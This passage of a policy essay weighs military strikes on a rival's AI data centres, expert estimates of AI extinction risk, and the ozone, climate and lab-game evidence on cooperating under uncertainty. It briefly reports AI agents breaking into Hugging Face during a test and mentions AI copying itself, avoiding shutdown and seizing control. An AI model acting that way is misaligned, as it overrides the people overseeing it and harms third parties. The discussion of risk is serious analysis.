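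Yudkowsky's clarification includes the extreme case in which Russia is certain to retaliate with nuclear weapons (*r* = 100%). With *W*/*L* at 0.3 and *q* at 50%, the threshold is 60%. Someone who thinks catastrophe nearly certain would still attack, but someone who puts it at 10% would be far below the threshold. This supports titotal's view that the verdict depends on how likely one thinks doom is. If *q* fell below 30%, however, the threshold would exceed 100%, and even Yudkowsky should not attack the Russian cluster.

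### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the option of waiting to learn more, which a government usually has. Crooked Timber's *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* (2004) argues that people who favour striking early tend to overstate the harm of waiting and understate how unpredictable their war would be. In 2003 the alternative to invading Iraq was to let the UN weapons inspectors finish their work. Waiting a few more months would have done little harm, and Iraq turned out to have no large stock of chemical or biological weapons.

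The second case, where the threshold was 30%, shows the value of waiting. Suppose the government puts *p* at 40%, and that the catastrophe would be a loss of 100 and the war a loss of 30. Attacking now cuts the expected loss from catastrophe by 4 and adds an expected loss of 3 from war, for a net gain of 1. Suppose also that within six months the government's spies can find out whether the true risk is 70% or 10%, which it thinks equally likely. If it waits and attacks only if the risk is 70%, it gains 4 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2. Waiting is then twice as good, as long as the catastrophe doesn't happen in the meantime and the target stays as easy to hit. If the rival spends those months dispersing its chips and *q* falls from 10% to 7%, attacking at once is slightly better.

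Waiting is also less safe with AI than it was in the Cold War. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that in a nuclear standoff, each side survives as long as both hold back. In a race to build advanced AI, it argues, one side's restraint doesn't stop the other from causing the catastrophe. This is a fair argument against waiting forever, but a weaker one against waiting a few months early in construction, when the data centre isn't yet running and can't hurt anyone.

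Leaders may also care more about the near future than the formula assumes. A war would start immediately, under the leader who ordered the attack, while the catastrophe might be years away, under a later leader. A leader who gives a later catastrophe half weight would have to be twice as sure of it before attacking, so a threshold of 6% becomes 12% and one of 50% becomes 100%. But leaders don't always discount the future. According to *Striking First*, published in 2006 by the RAND Corporation, an American defence research organisation, German leaders went to war in 1914 partly because they thought Russia would soon be too strong to defeat. They had overestimated how fast Russia was growing. A government could make the same mistake about a rival's AI.

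The formula also assumes that a project which causes no catastrophe is worth nothing to the attacker. Suppose that a safe AI would bring the attacking country new medicines and other benefits worth 5% of *L*. The government should then attack only if *pqL* exceeds *rW* plus the benefits it expects to destroy, and the threshold in the first case rises from 6% to about 10%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic model of a moratorium, includes an outcome called a safe loss, in which the rival wins but the losing side comes to no harm. Governments may expect losing to harm them, however. If a government expected harm equal to 5% of *L* from the rival's dominance, the threshold would instead fall from 6% to about 1%, and it might attack with almost no fear of extinction. Supporters of a ban should worry about this, because a government could use the danger of extinction as an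 excuse to attack a competitor.

A state could also try covert sabotage. Suppose this has a 20% chance of averting the catastrophe and adds one percentage point to the risk of war. With *W*/*L* at 0.3, sabotage is better than doing nothing once *p* passes 1.5%. If bombing has the same odds as in the first case, the option of sabotage raises the threshold for bombing from 6% to 9%, which supports titotal's point that a frightened world would have better choices. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the threat of cyberattacks and other sabotage could deter rivals without any treaty.

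A bargain might be better still. Fearon points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that war is destructive and risky, so both sides should normally prefer some settlement to fighting. For example, the rival might accept inspectors in return for chips. The attacker would then avoid a war, and the rival would keep its data centre. The main obstacle is that neither side can be sure the other will keep the bargain (the commitment problem).

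International law is a further deterrent. *Striking First* explains that a state may normally strike first in self-defence only if it is nearly certain that an attack on it is imminent, and that most legal scholars do not relax this rule when the potential harm is greater. A 5% chance of extinction might justify an attack under the formula, but would count for almost nothing in law. *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* (Posner and Sykes, 2005) models the decision to use force against "rogue" states and argues that the law should sometimes allow it earlier. Until it does, a government that bombs a data centre because of a probability estimate will probably lose allies and trade, even if the estimate is right.

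### Why a threat has to be believed

A government that threatens to bomb a rival's data centre would much rather the rival stopped building, but the rival will stop only if it thinks an attack is likely enough. Suppose the rival would gain *V* by finishing its project and lose *K* if someone attacked it. It should stop if it thinks the chance of an attack is above *V*/(*V* + *K*). If *K* is four times *V*, the threshold is 20%, so even a doubtful threat can deter. But suppose the rival sees the project as a route to world dominance and an attack as the loss of one expensive building, so that *K* is only a quarter of *V*. It will then carry on unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above 80%.

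The rival's estimate of that chance depends on what it thinks the other government privately believes. Suppose a government would attack only if it put the risk of catastrophe at 30% or higher. If the rival suspects that the government's private estimate is 10%, it will expect no attack, whatever the government says publicly. A government with a 10% estimate also has good reason to claim 50%, since the claim might stop the rival without a fight. The rival knows this and discounts such claims. States know things about their own payoffs that others don't and have an incentive to misrepresent them, which Powell (2006) treats as one of the general causes of war.

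In a dispute about missiles, each side can at least count the other's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is much harder to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so governments will probably reach different conclusions about the balance of power. A government's fear of extinction is even harder to check, because it rests on an argument about machines that nobody has built.

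Past mistakes make governments harder to believe. *Striking First* predicted that after Iraq, American intelligence about dangerous weapons and American leaders who wanted to strike first would be far less credible. People would be just as suspicious of a claim that a foreign data centre threatened all of humanity, and most would have no way to check it.

The most convincing evidence of fear would be hard to fake. If the United States shut down its own largest training runs and let inspectors confirm it, China would have much better reason to think the fear was real. The TIME article makes a similar point, that China would need to see that America was not seeking an advantage. If a government lets its own companies race while threatening to bomb a rival for doing the same, it will look as if it is trying to win.

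A rival that threatens nuclear retaliation raises *r*, and so raises the attacker's threshold, perhaps beyond 100%. The attacker could remove that danger only by destroying the rival's whole arsenal first. *Strategic Preemption* gives the condition for such a strike to be worthwhile. Leaving aside the burden of mounting it, the gain from success must be at least (1 − π)/π times the damage from retaliation, where π is the chance of destroying the arsenal. If π is 50%, the gain must at least equal the damage, and if π is 10%, it must be at least nine times as large. Yudkowsky's conventional strike leaves the arsenal untouched, so the attacker would be relying entirely on the rival's reluctance to start a nuclear war over a data centre.

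Each government may then expect the other to give way. Yudkowsky's public warnings are meant to prevent this. He argues that they would be needed even if the data centre were harmless, because the governments' beliefs would cause the war. He is right that silence would be worse if a government really meant to attack. But a bluffing government would issue the same warning, so the rival can learn little from the warning alone. A public promise to attack does make backing down more humiliating, which gives the rival some reason to take it seriously. The same humiliation could also push a government to attack even after it had come to think the danger was smaller.

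A large accident would be stronger evidence of the enforcers' fear than any announcement. If an AI killed millions of people, as in titotal's exception, other governments would no longer have to guess whether that fear was real. But the rival would have seen the same accident and might well stop building without being threatened.

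## How far experts disagree about extinction

Without such an accident, a government would have to rely on experts, who are badly divided. Informed people put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, or permanently take power from it, anywhere from about one in a thousand to near certainty.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that polled machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It asks how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 1,321 researchers who answered that question in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

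AI Impacts published its latest round in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, with some as high as 100%.

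The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean barely rose. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump that far when only a modest share of them change their minds. The typical researcher had probably become a little more worried.

The researchers disagreed about how to respond to the risk. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. More of them reported substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information (83%) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46%). In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. It is possible but strange to believe in a 10% chance of catastrophe and worry more about false information, and some respondents may not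 have meant the 10% literally.

The answers were also 21 months old when published. The news site Cybernews ran a newer poll in October 2026, but it had only 103 respondents and is much weaker evidence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% of them found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 8% found it not at all plausible.

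### Experts and superforecasters

Researchers who build AI have no special training in prediction, so the Forecasting Research Institute compared experts with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Participants included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), though only some of the experts specialised in AI.

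The AI specialists gave a median estimate of 12% for the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median was 2.1%. For extinction, the medians were 3% among the specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

The superforecasters have underestimated progress in AI, so their general record may be a weak reason to favour their lower figures. In 2022 they gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. That is only one question, and forecasters who predict mathematics results well may not predict extinction well.

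The gap was smaller in spring 2026. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, gives the institute's current panel's median probabilities for a catastrophe of the same size by 2100 as 5% among experts and 2.4% among superforecasters. The panel has different members, including economists and policy specialists, so the change doesn't mean that experts have become less worried. The survey closed on 10 June, weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

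The panel thought much of the danger depends on how fast AI advances. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and at 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

### What divides the worried from the sceptical

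In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, and had them study and debate the risk for eight weeks. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median sceptic's estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments. The participants had put in substantial effort, with the median sceptic spending 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's case well.

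The two groups agreed on more than those numbers suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. They differed most on timing. The worried group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop lethal goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

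The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the extinction of large animals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. One reader of the study defended the worried group's long arguments by pointing out that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to explain why the future will differ from the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong. The second reader has a point, but the absence of past disasters is also weak evidence that a new technology is safe.

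Both groups thought it would matter whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar organisation found by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Yet the institute expected the answer to one of the best questions it found to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The Hugging Face break-in is closer to the kind of real demonstration the sceptics wanted than anything they could see in 2023, although hacking a company is still far from causing human extinction.

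Ignorance of the arguments explains some of the disagreement outside such studies. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that one camp sees AI as a controllable tool and the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would have the same reasons to stay running. The least worried experts knew the fewest such ideas. But worried people may read more about the subject, and the sceptics of 2023 learned the arguments without changing their minds.

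### Why a single median misleads

The table shows how much the answer depends on whom one asks and about what.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.4% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 5% |
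| Machine-learning researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| 11 worried experts, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | about 50% |

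The Harvard audience answered almost the same question that had produced a median of 5% in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend. AI Impacts may have a milder version of this problem, since only about one in ten invited researchers replied. In the extreme case where everyone who didn't reply would have answered below 10%, only about 4% of the people invited would answer 10% or higher, as half the respondents did. That case is far-fetched because AI Impacts found in 2023 that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, but worried people within each group may still have been more willing to reply.

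The bias could also be in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. AI Impacts thinks its latest sample has too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues it sampled.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the extinction question's framing, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that people underrate the survey because they misunderstand its methods. Framing does matter in these surveys. In the latest round, researchers gave 2042 as the year when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 as the year when every occupation could be automated. The two questions are so similar that the 56-year gap is hard to explain,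 and people who answer them so differently may not have stable views about extinction either.

Surveys also define "catastrophe" differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts a million deaths or a $100 billion loss as catastrophic, and reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results within five years. The institute's median expert gave only a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030.

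Even the AI Impacts question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an AI which destroyed the world's institutions would still need a way to kill all the scattered survivors, so extinction alone must be less likely than extinction or disempowerment. A state may also regard permanent disempowerment as a smaller loss than extinction, and so could require a higher probability of the combined outcome before acting.

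Most of these figures also depend on what the forecasters expect governments to do. Some members of the institute's panel expected warning events to trigger protective measures before a tenth of humanity died, and a commenter on Hanania's article suspected that some optimists were assuming governments would ban or curb the technology. If a forecast is low because the forecaster expected governments to act, an official who takes it as a reason to do nothing may make catastrophe more likely than forecast. The action threshold applies to the probability of catastrophe if a dangerous project continues, which could be considerably higher than the survey figures.

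### What a leader would hear in late 2026

Some AI experts were giving alarming warnings in September 2026. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who still works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

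Some estimates were much higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites an undated estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Williams's applies only if neither happens.

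Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is more tentative. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he calls a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but adds that nobody knows how to estimate it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, is the nearest thing to an official assessment, and it reports that experts disagree about the likelihood of losing control of AI. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* ranked reducing the risk of extinction from AI alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues think such warnings deserve attention partly because many of the signatories were independent of the AI industry. That answers the suspicion that the warnings are marketing, but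 people could sign the statement whether they put the risk at 1% or 90%.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed the fear of extinction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, since there are no similar past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from. They are right about the evidence, but a government that ignores the estimates still has to decide whether to let a project continue, and letting it continue makes sense only if the risk is low enough.

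Asking more experts might not settle the disagreement. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk before 2050. Three mathematics professors put it between 60% and 80%, others called the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number. Chatbots would be a worse source. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, but warns that the answers probably echo published polls and the models' training, so the 10% should not count as independent evidence.

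Chinese leaders would hear some of the same warnings from within China. Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, co-wrote a 2024 *Science* article on extreme AI risks with Hinton and Bengio, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, signed the 2023 statement. China's official AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 raised the possibility that AI could acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. The 2025 version made preventing loss of control one of its principles. So a Chinese official can discuss the danger without contradicting the government. But the framework is guidance for managing AI as China develops it, and it gives no probability to compare with a threshold for action.

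### Does disagreement stop governments from acting?

Even when experts disagree, a leader who averages their estimates can end up with a high one. If a president gave equal weight to the two groups in the 2023 study, the average of their estimates, 20% and 0.12%, would be about 10%. It would still be about 10% if the sceptics had answered 0.01% instead of 0.12%. The average would fall below 1% only if the president gave the sceptics more than 95% of the weight, and few outsiders could justify that much confidence in either group.

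Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds to a simple average. It gives very low estimates more influence, and here it produces about 1.7%. In the easiest of the previous section's invented cases, where the threshold for an attack was 6%, the simple average is above the threshold and the geometric mean is below it. In the case with a 30% threshold, an attack would not be justified even if every sceptic came round to the worried group's estimate of 20%.

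Leaders usually listen to a few advisers they trust rather than averaging expert opinion, and they sometimes act on disputed evidence, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, relied on AI developers' own warnings. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026) quotes her as saying that if the people developing the technology are clear, "then we should be too". She invited the leading companies to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to control the pace. In June the American government had gone further and suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, although the experts on the institute's panel had just put the risk of a global AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. These steps didn't require an expert consensus. They also carried no serious risk of war, so they are better evidence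 that governments will restrict AI than that they will attack a rival over it.

Voters may also push leaders to act before the experts agree. Dima describes a Politico poll of adults in six Western countries. In each country, more than half saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and around half favoured a pause. A pause at home or a negotiated ban might therefore be popular, though this poll is no better evidence of support for a war than the 2025 American poll.

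Disagreement among experts most helps leaders who already want to continue developing AI. They can cite a distinguished scientist who supports them without lying about the state of the evidence. A president who hopes to win the race can promise to act when the science is clearer, knowing that the 2023 study gives little reason to expect agreement soon. The president could also cite the AI Impacts survey, in which a third of researchers said they would be happiest with faster progress.

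Expert disagreement also gives a rival another reason to doubt that a government's fear is sincere. If Washington cited Hubinger and Christiano while demanding that China shut down a data centre, Beijing could cite other Americans who thought the danger was tiny, and might suspect that Washington had picked its experts to suit its policy. The demand would be more convincing if China's own scientists had already given their leaders the same warning in private.

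## What uncertainty did to cooperation on ozone, on climate and in experiments

Governments have negotiated over disputed dangers before. They agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but they have done much less about climate change. Two treaties are too few to show why the outcomes differed, so researchers have also paid students to play games in which a group must cooperate to avoid a loss.

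### How likely the disaster has to be

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put players in groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, players could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they lost it all with a probability they knew from the start. When the risk of loss was 90%, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50% only one of ten did, and at 10% none did.

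Players in the groups facing a 10% risk had a good financial reason not to contribute. A player who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20. If nobody paid anything, each player would keep an average of €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at a 50% risk and €4 at a 90% risk. Cooperating clearly left players with more money only at the 90% risk, and half the groups facing that risk still missed the target.

Talking seems to help players cooperate. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, ran a similar game in which players were certain to lose 90% of their remaining money if they failed. Players could propose a group target twice, and all ten groups reached €120. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found that communication improved results, although it had no effect on committed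 free riders.

### Not knowing where the danger starts

People can be unsure how bad a disaster would be, or how far they can go before they cause it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the two kinds of uncertainty separately on 400 students in groups of ten.

Each student started with €31 and could spend up to €11 on poker chips, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. All ten players received €0.05 for every chip anyone bought. In the basic version, each player lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. In a second version the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and in a third the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. In a fourth, both the loss and the threshold were uncertain. Players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions before buying, and a computerised wheel then determined any uncertain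 loss or threshold.

Eight of the ten groups in the basic version avoided disaster, as did all ten groups for which only the size of the loss was uncertain. None of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold avoided it. These groups bought fewer than 80 chips on average, about half as many as the other groups, although they had proposed higher targets. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% of players bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

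This is because a known threshold makes each player's contribution decisive. Suppose the threshold is 150 and each player plans to buy 15 chips. A player who buys one fewer saves €1 but gives up €0.05 and causes a €15 loss, so nobody has a reason to buy fewer. The same is true if the loss might be €10 or €20.

Now suppose the threshold is somewhere between 100 and 200, and everyone plans to buy 20 chips. Buying one fewer raises the risk of disaster by one percentage point, which costs the player €0.15 on average. Adding the €0.05 brings the loss to €0.20, which leaves the player €0.80 better off. The other nine players have the same incentive, so the total falls until disaster is certain. Each player would have ended up with €30 if everyone had bought all their chips, and with only €16 if nobody had bought any.

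This second situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by holding back even though all lose if everyone does. The first is a coordination game, in which players want to do their part as long as they expect the others to. Barrett had worked out the theory in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. For these prices and losses, the coordination game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the range of possible thresholds is about 16 chips wide, which is the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 that a player saves on each chip.

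*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested that prediction with five ranges and ten groups for each.

| Possible thresholds (chips) | Groups that avoided disaster for certain | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
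| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of escaping disaster, but every group in the third row suffered it. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups, so only the three middle rows are new evidence.

### Does the result hold up?

The effect was weaker when people played for several rounds and could see what the others were paying. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a ten-round game with 240 people at an Australian university. On average, groups had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster when they knew the threshold was $120, and a 42% chance when they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240.

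That gap makes the second set of groups look less cooperative than they were. Reaching a threshold of $240 would have taken all their money, so full safety was not worth buying. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that a perfectly cooperative group would have paid about $107 for a 44% chance of escaping, and the real groups paid $101 on average. The results were similar in the European game, where Dannenberg and colleagues put the best total at €100 and the groups averaged €101. In both studies uncertainty made safety too expensive, but most people still cooperated. The evidence that cooperation collapses comes mainly from Barrett and Dannenberg's game, in which players bought their chips once and could rely only on each other's promises.

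Dannenberg and colleagues also ran a version in which players did not know the odds of each possible threshold. Average payments fell to €83, and 40% of players said they had paid less than they planned because the others had paid little, compared with 3% when the threshold was known. AI is most like this version, because nobody can give reliable odds for where the danger starts. However, *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that some other studies found no significant difference between known and unknown odds.

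When players didn't know the odds, their first-round payments predicted well what the group would later pay, while their proposals predicted little, probably because only the payments required them to give something up. A government that pauses one of its own large training runs would also be giving something up at the start.

Better information seemed to help only if it was precise. Halfway through some of their games, Hurlstone and colleagues announced a narrower range of possible thresholds. A range of $84 to $156 made no real difference. A range of $108 to $132 raised the average chance of escape to 61%, though with only ten groups in each version, that could be luck. Only two of those ten groups paid the $132 needed to guarantee escape, which was $2 more per person than an equal split of $120.

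### Ozone: a treaty signed before the science was settled

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in fridges, foam and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

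When governments met in Montreal in September 1987, researchers still disagreed about the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. Some blamed CFCs, while others suspected changes in the winds or the sun's activity. No one yet had clear proof of serious ozone loss elsewhere. Two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol anyway, and promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Two weeks later, scientists announced aircraft measurements that tied the hole to chlorine from CFCs. In 1990, governments agreed to a full phase-out.

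The treaty was cheap, which helped. Substitutes looked likely to cost several times as much as CFCs, but CFCs were a small part of the price of a fridge. DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives in about five years if there was a market for them. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion over many decades, and put the benefits at more than a trillion dollars even if the country acted alone. By those estimates the United States, the most important country, was never in a prisoner's dilemma, because it gained from cutting CFCs whatever the others did.

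Other countries might still have profited by staying out and taking over the market. The protocol therefore required members to stop buying CFCs from outsiders, and later to stop selling to them and to refuse some products containing CFCs. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that such penalties turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. A country that would lose more from the trade restrictions than it would gain by free riding wants to join, provided it expects others to join too. Countries had some assurance of that because the protocol took effect only after countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it.

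Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the ozone treaty, but its trade penalties were not the only reason. China and India stayed out until richer members agreed in 1990 to help pay poorer countries' costs.

Two great powers later had trouble complying. Russia said in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other members limited its exports, foreign donors helped pay to close its factories, and production stopped in 2000. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that somebody was releasing a banned CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell. So other countries can get a nuclear-armed state to correct a breach without threatening force, at least when the state has little to gain from the breach.

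### Climate: firmer science and weaker enforcement

In 2021 the United Nations' climate panel called it unequivocal that people had warmed the planet, but the climate treaties had become less binding as the science improved. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for rich countries. A country that missed its limit had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%, but it could avoid this by refusing to take part in that period. The United States never ratified the protocol. Canada, which was far over its limit, announced in 2011 that it was leaving and faced no penalty. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own targets, and the committee that reviews compliance cannot punish them. The United States has left that agreement twice.

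Barrett and Dannenberg think uncertainty about the threshold explains much of this. In 2009 governments agreed to keep warming below 2°C, but as Hurlstone and colleagues point out, scientists had never agreed that danger begins at that level. A year later governments were already discussing 1.5°C. Their pledges then fell short of their own target, as the students' pledges did when the threshold was uncertain. Barrett told Climate Central, a climate news organisation, that the uncertainty would have to fall almost to zero to change governments' incentives, and that it could never fall that far.

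Uncertainty about the climate is also a reason for the world as a whole to cut emissions faster, even though it may make each country more tempted to do less. *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues, 2014) shows that uncertainty raises the expected damage if each extra degree of warming does more harm than the last. For example, if damage is the square of the warming, three degrees for certain does 9 units of damage, while an even chance of two or four degrees does 10 on average.

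But cost may matter more than uncertainty in the case of climate. Replacing CFCs mostly affected a few industries, whereas cutting carbon dioxide affects electricity, transport, steel and farming, and most of the benefit comes decades later and in other countries. Trade penalties are also harder to threaten. Almost every product takes fossil fuel to make, so a country that refused to import any of them would badly damage its own economy. In 2026 the European Union began a milder penalty, charging for the carbon emitted in making certain imports. The climate record fits the experiments, but it would probably look much the same if cost alone explained it.

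### What carries over to AI

The two treaties weaken the idea that a ban on superintelligence must wait for experts to agree. Governments signed the ozone treaty before there was a consensus, and a consensus on climate didn't get them to accept real penalties. The losses they expected from complying probably mattered more in both cases. A leading country could lose far more from a ban on superintelligence than it did from giving up CFCs.

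The chip game gives some reason for hope about AI. As long as the others hold back, a player does better to hold back too if the disaster would take more than the player could gain by moving through the whole uncertain range. That gain is the gain per step times the number of steps in the range. With thresholds from 100 to 200 chips, it was €95 and the loss only €15, so the game did not meet this condition. With AI, a government would weigh the whole gain from pushing through the danger zone against the loss of everyone's lives. If it was sure that a fatal threshold lay somewhere ahead, it might stop even with no idea where.

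But many experts doubt that there is such a threshold. A president who puts the chance at 5% may still decide that a larger model is worth the risk. In the students' game, everyone knew that disaster was certain if the group did nothing.

Another kind of uncertainty, about whether anyone can build superintelligence, could make a pause easier. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, it gives two states less reason to race to build it, so a pause suits both of them in more cases. This is compatible with the experiments, because the uncertainty here is about the prize. In the same model, the temptation to race is greatest when the two states are almost level, which is a bad sign for a pause if China is only a few months behind.

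Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race between two AI companies and suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading company gets ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if this risk is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer stable and they keep pace with safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

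Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both companies raced and by 10% if both kept pace with safety research. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk of catastrophe is constant, both do better by slowing down only if that risk is above 10% a year. A 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade is only about 1% a year, so even frightened companies might race if they cared only about profit. Governments should care about much more than profit. But the two companies in the model know exactly where safety research stands, and real governments do not. Fudenberg and Koh also find that slowing down is harder to sustain if each side can hide its progress for a while.

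The experiments' success rates do not carry over directly to AI. The players were mostly students with about €30 or €40 at stake, and none of them could gain power over the others by letting the group fail, so the results are probably too optimistic about AI. But the United States and China are only two governments, and they can talk for years and watch each other's data centres. That should make cooperation easier for them than it was for ten anonymous students who chose once.

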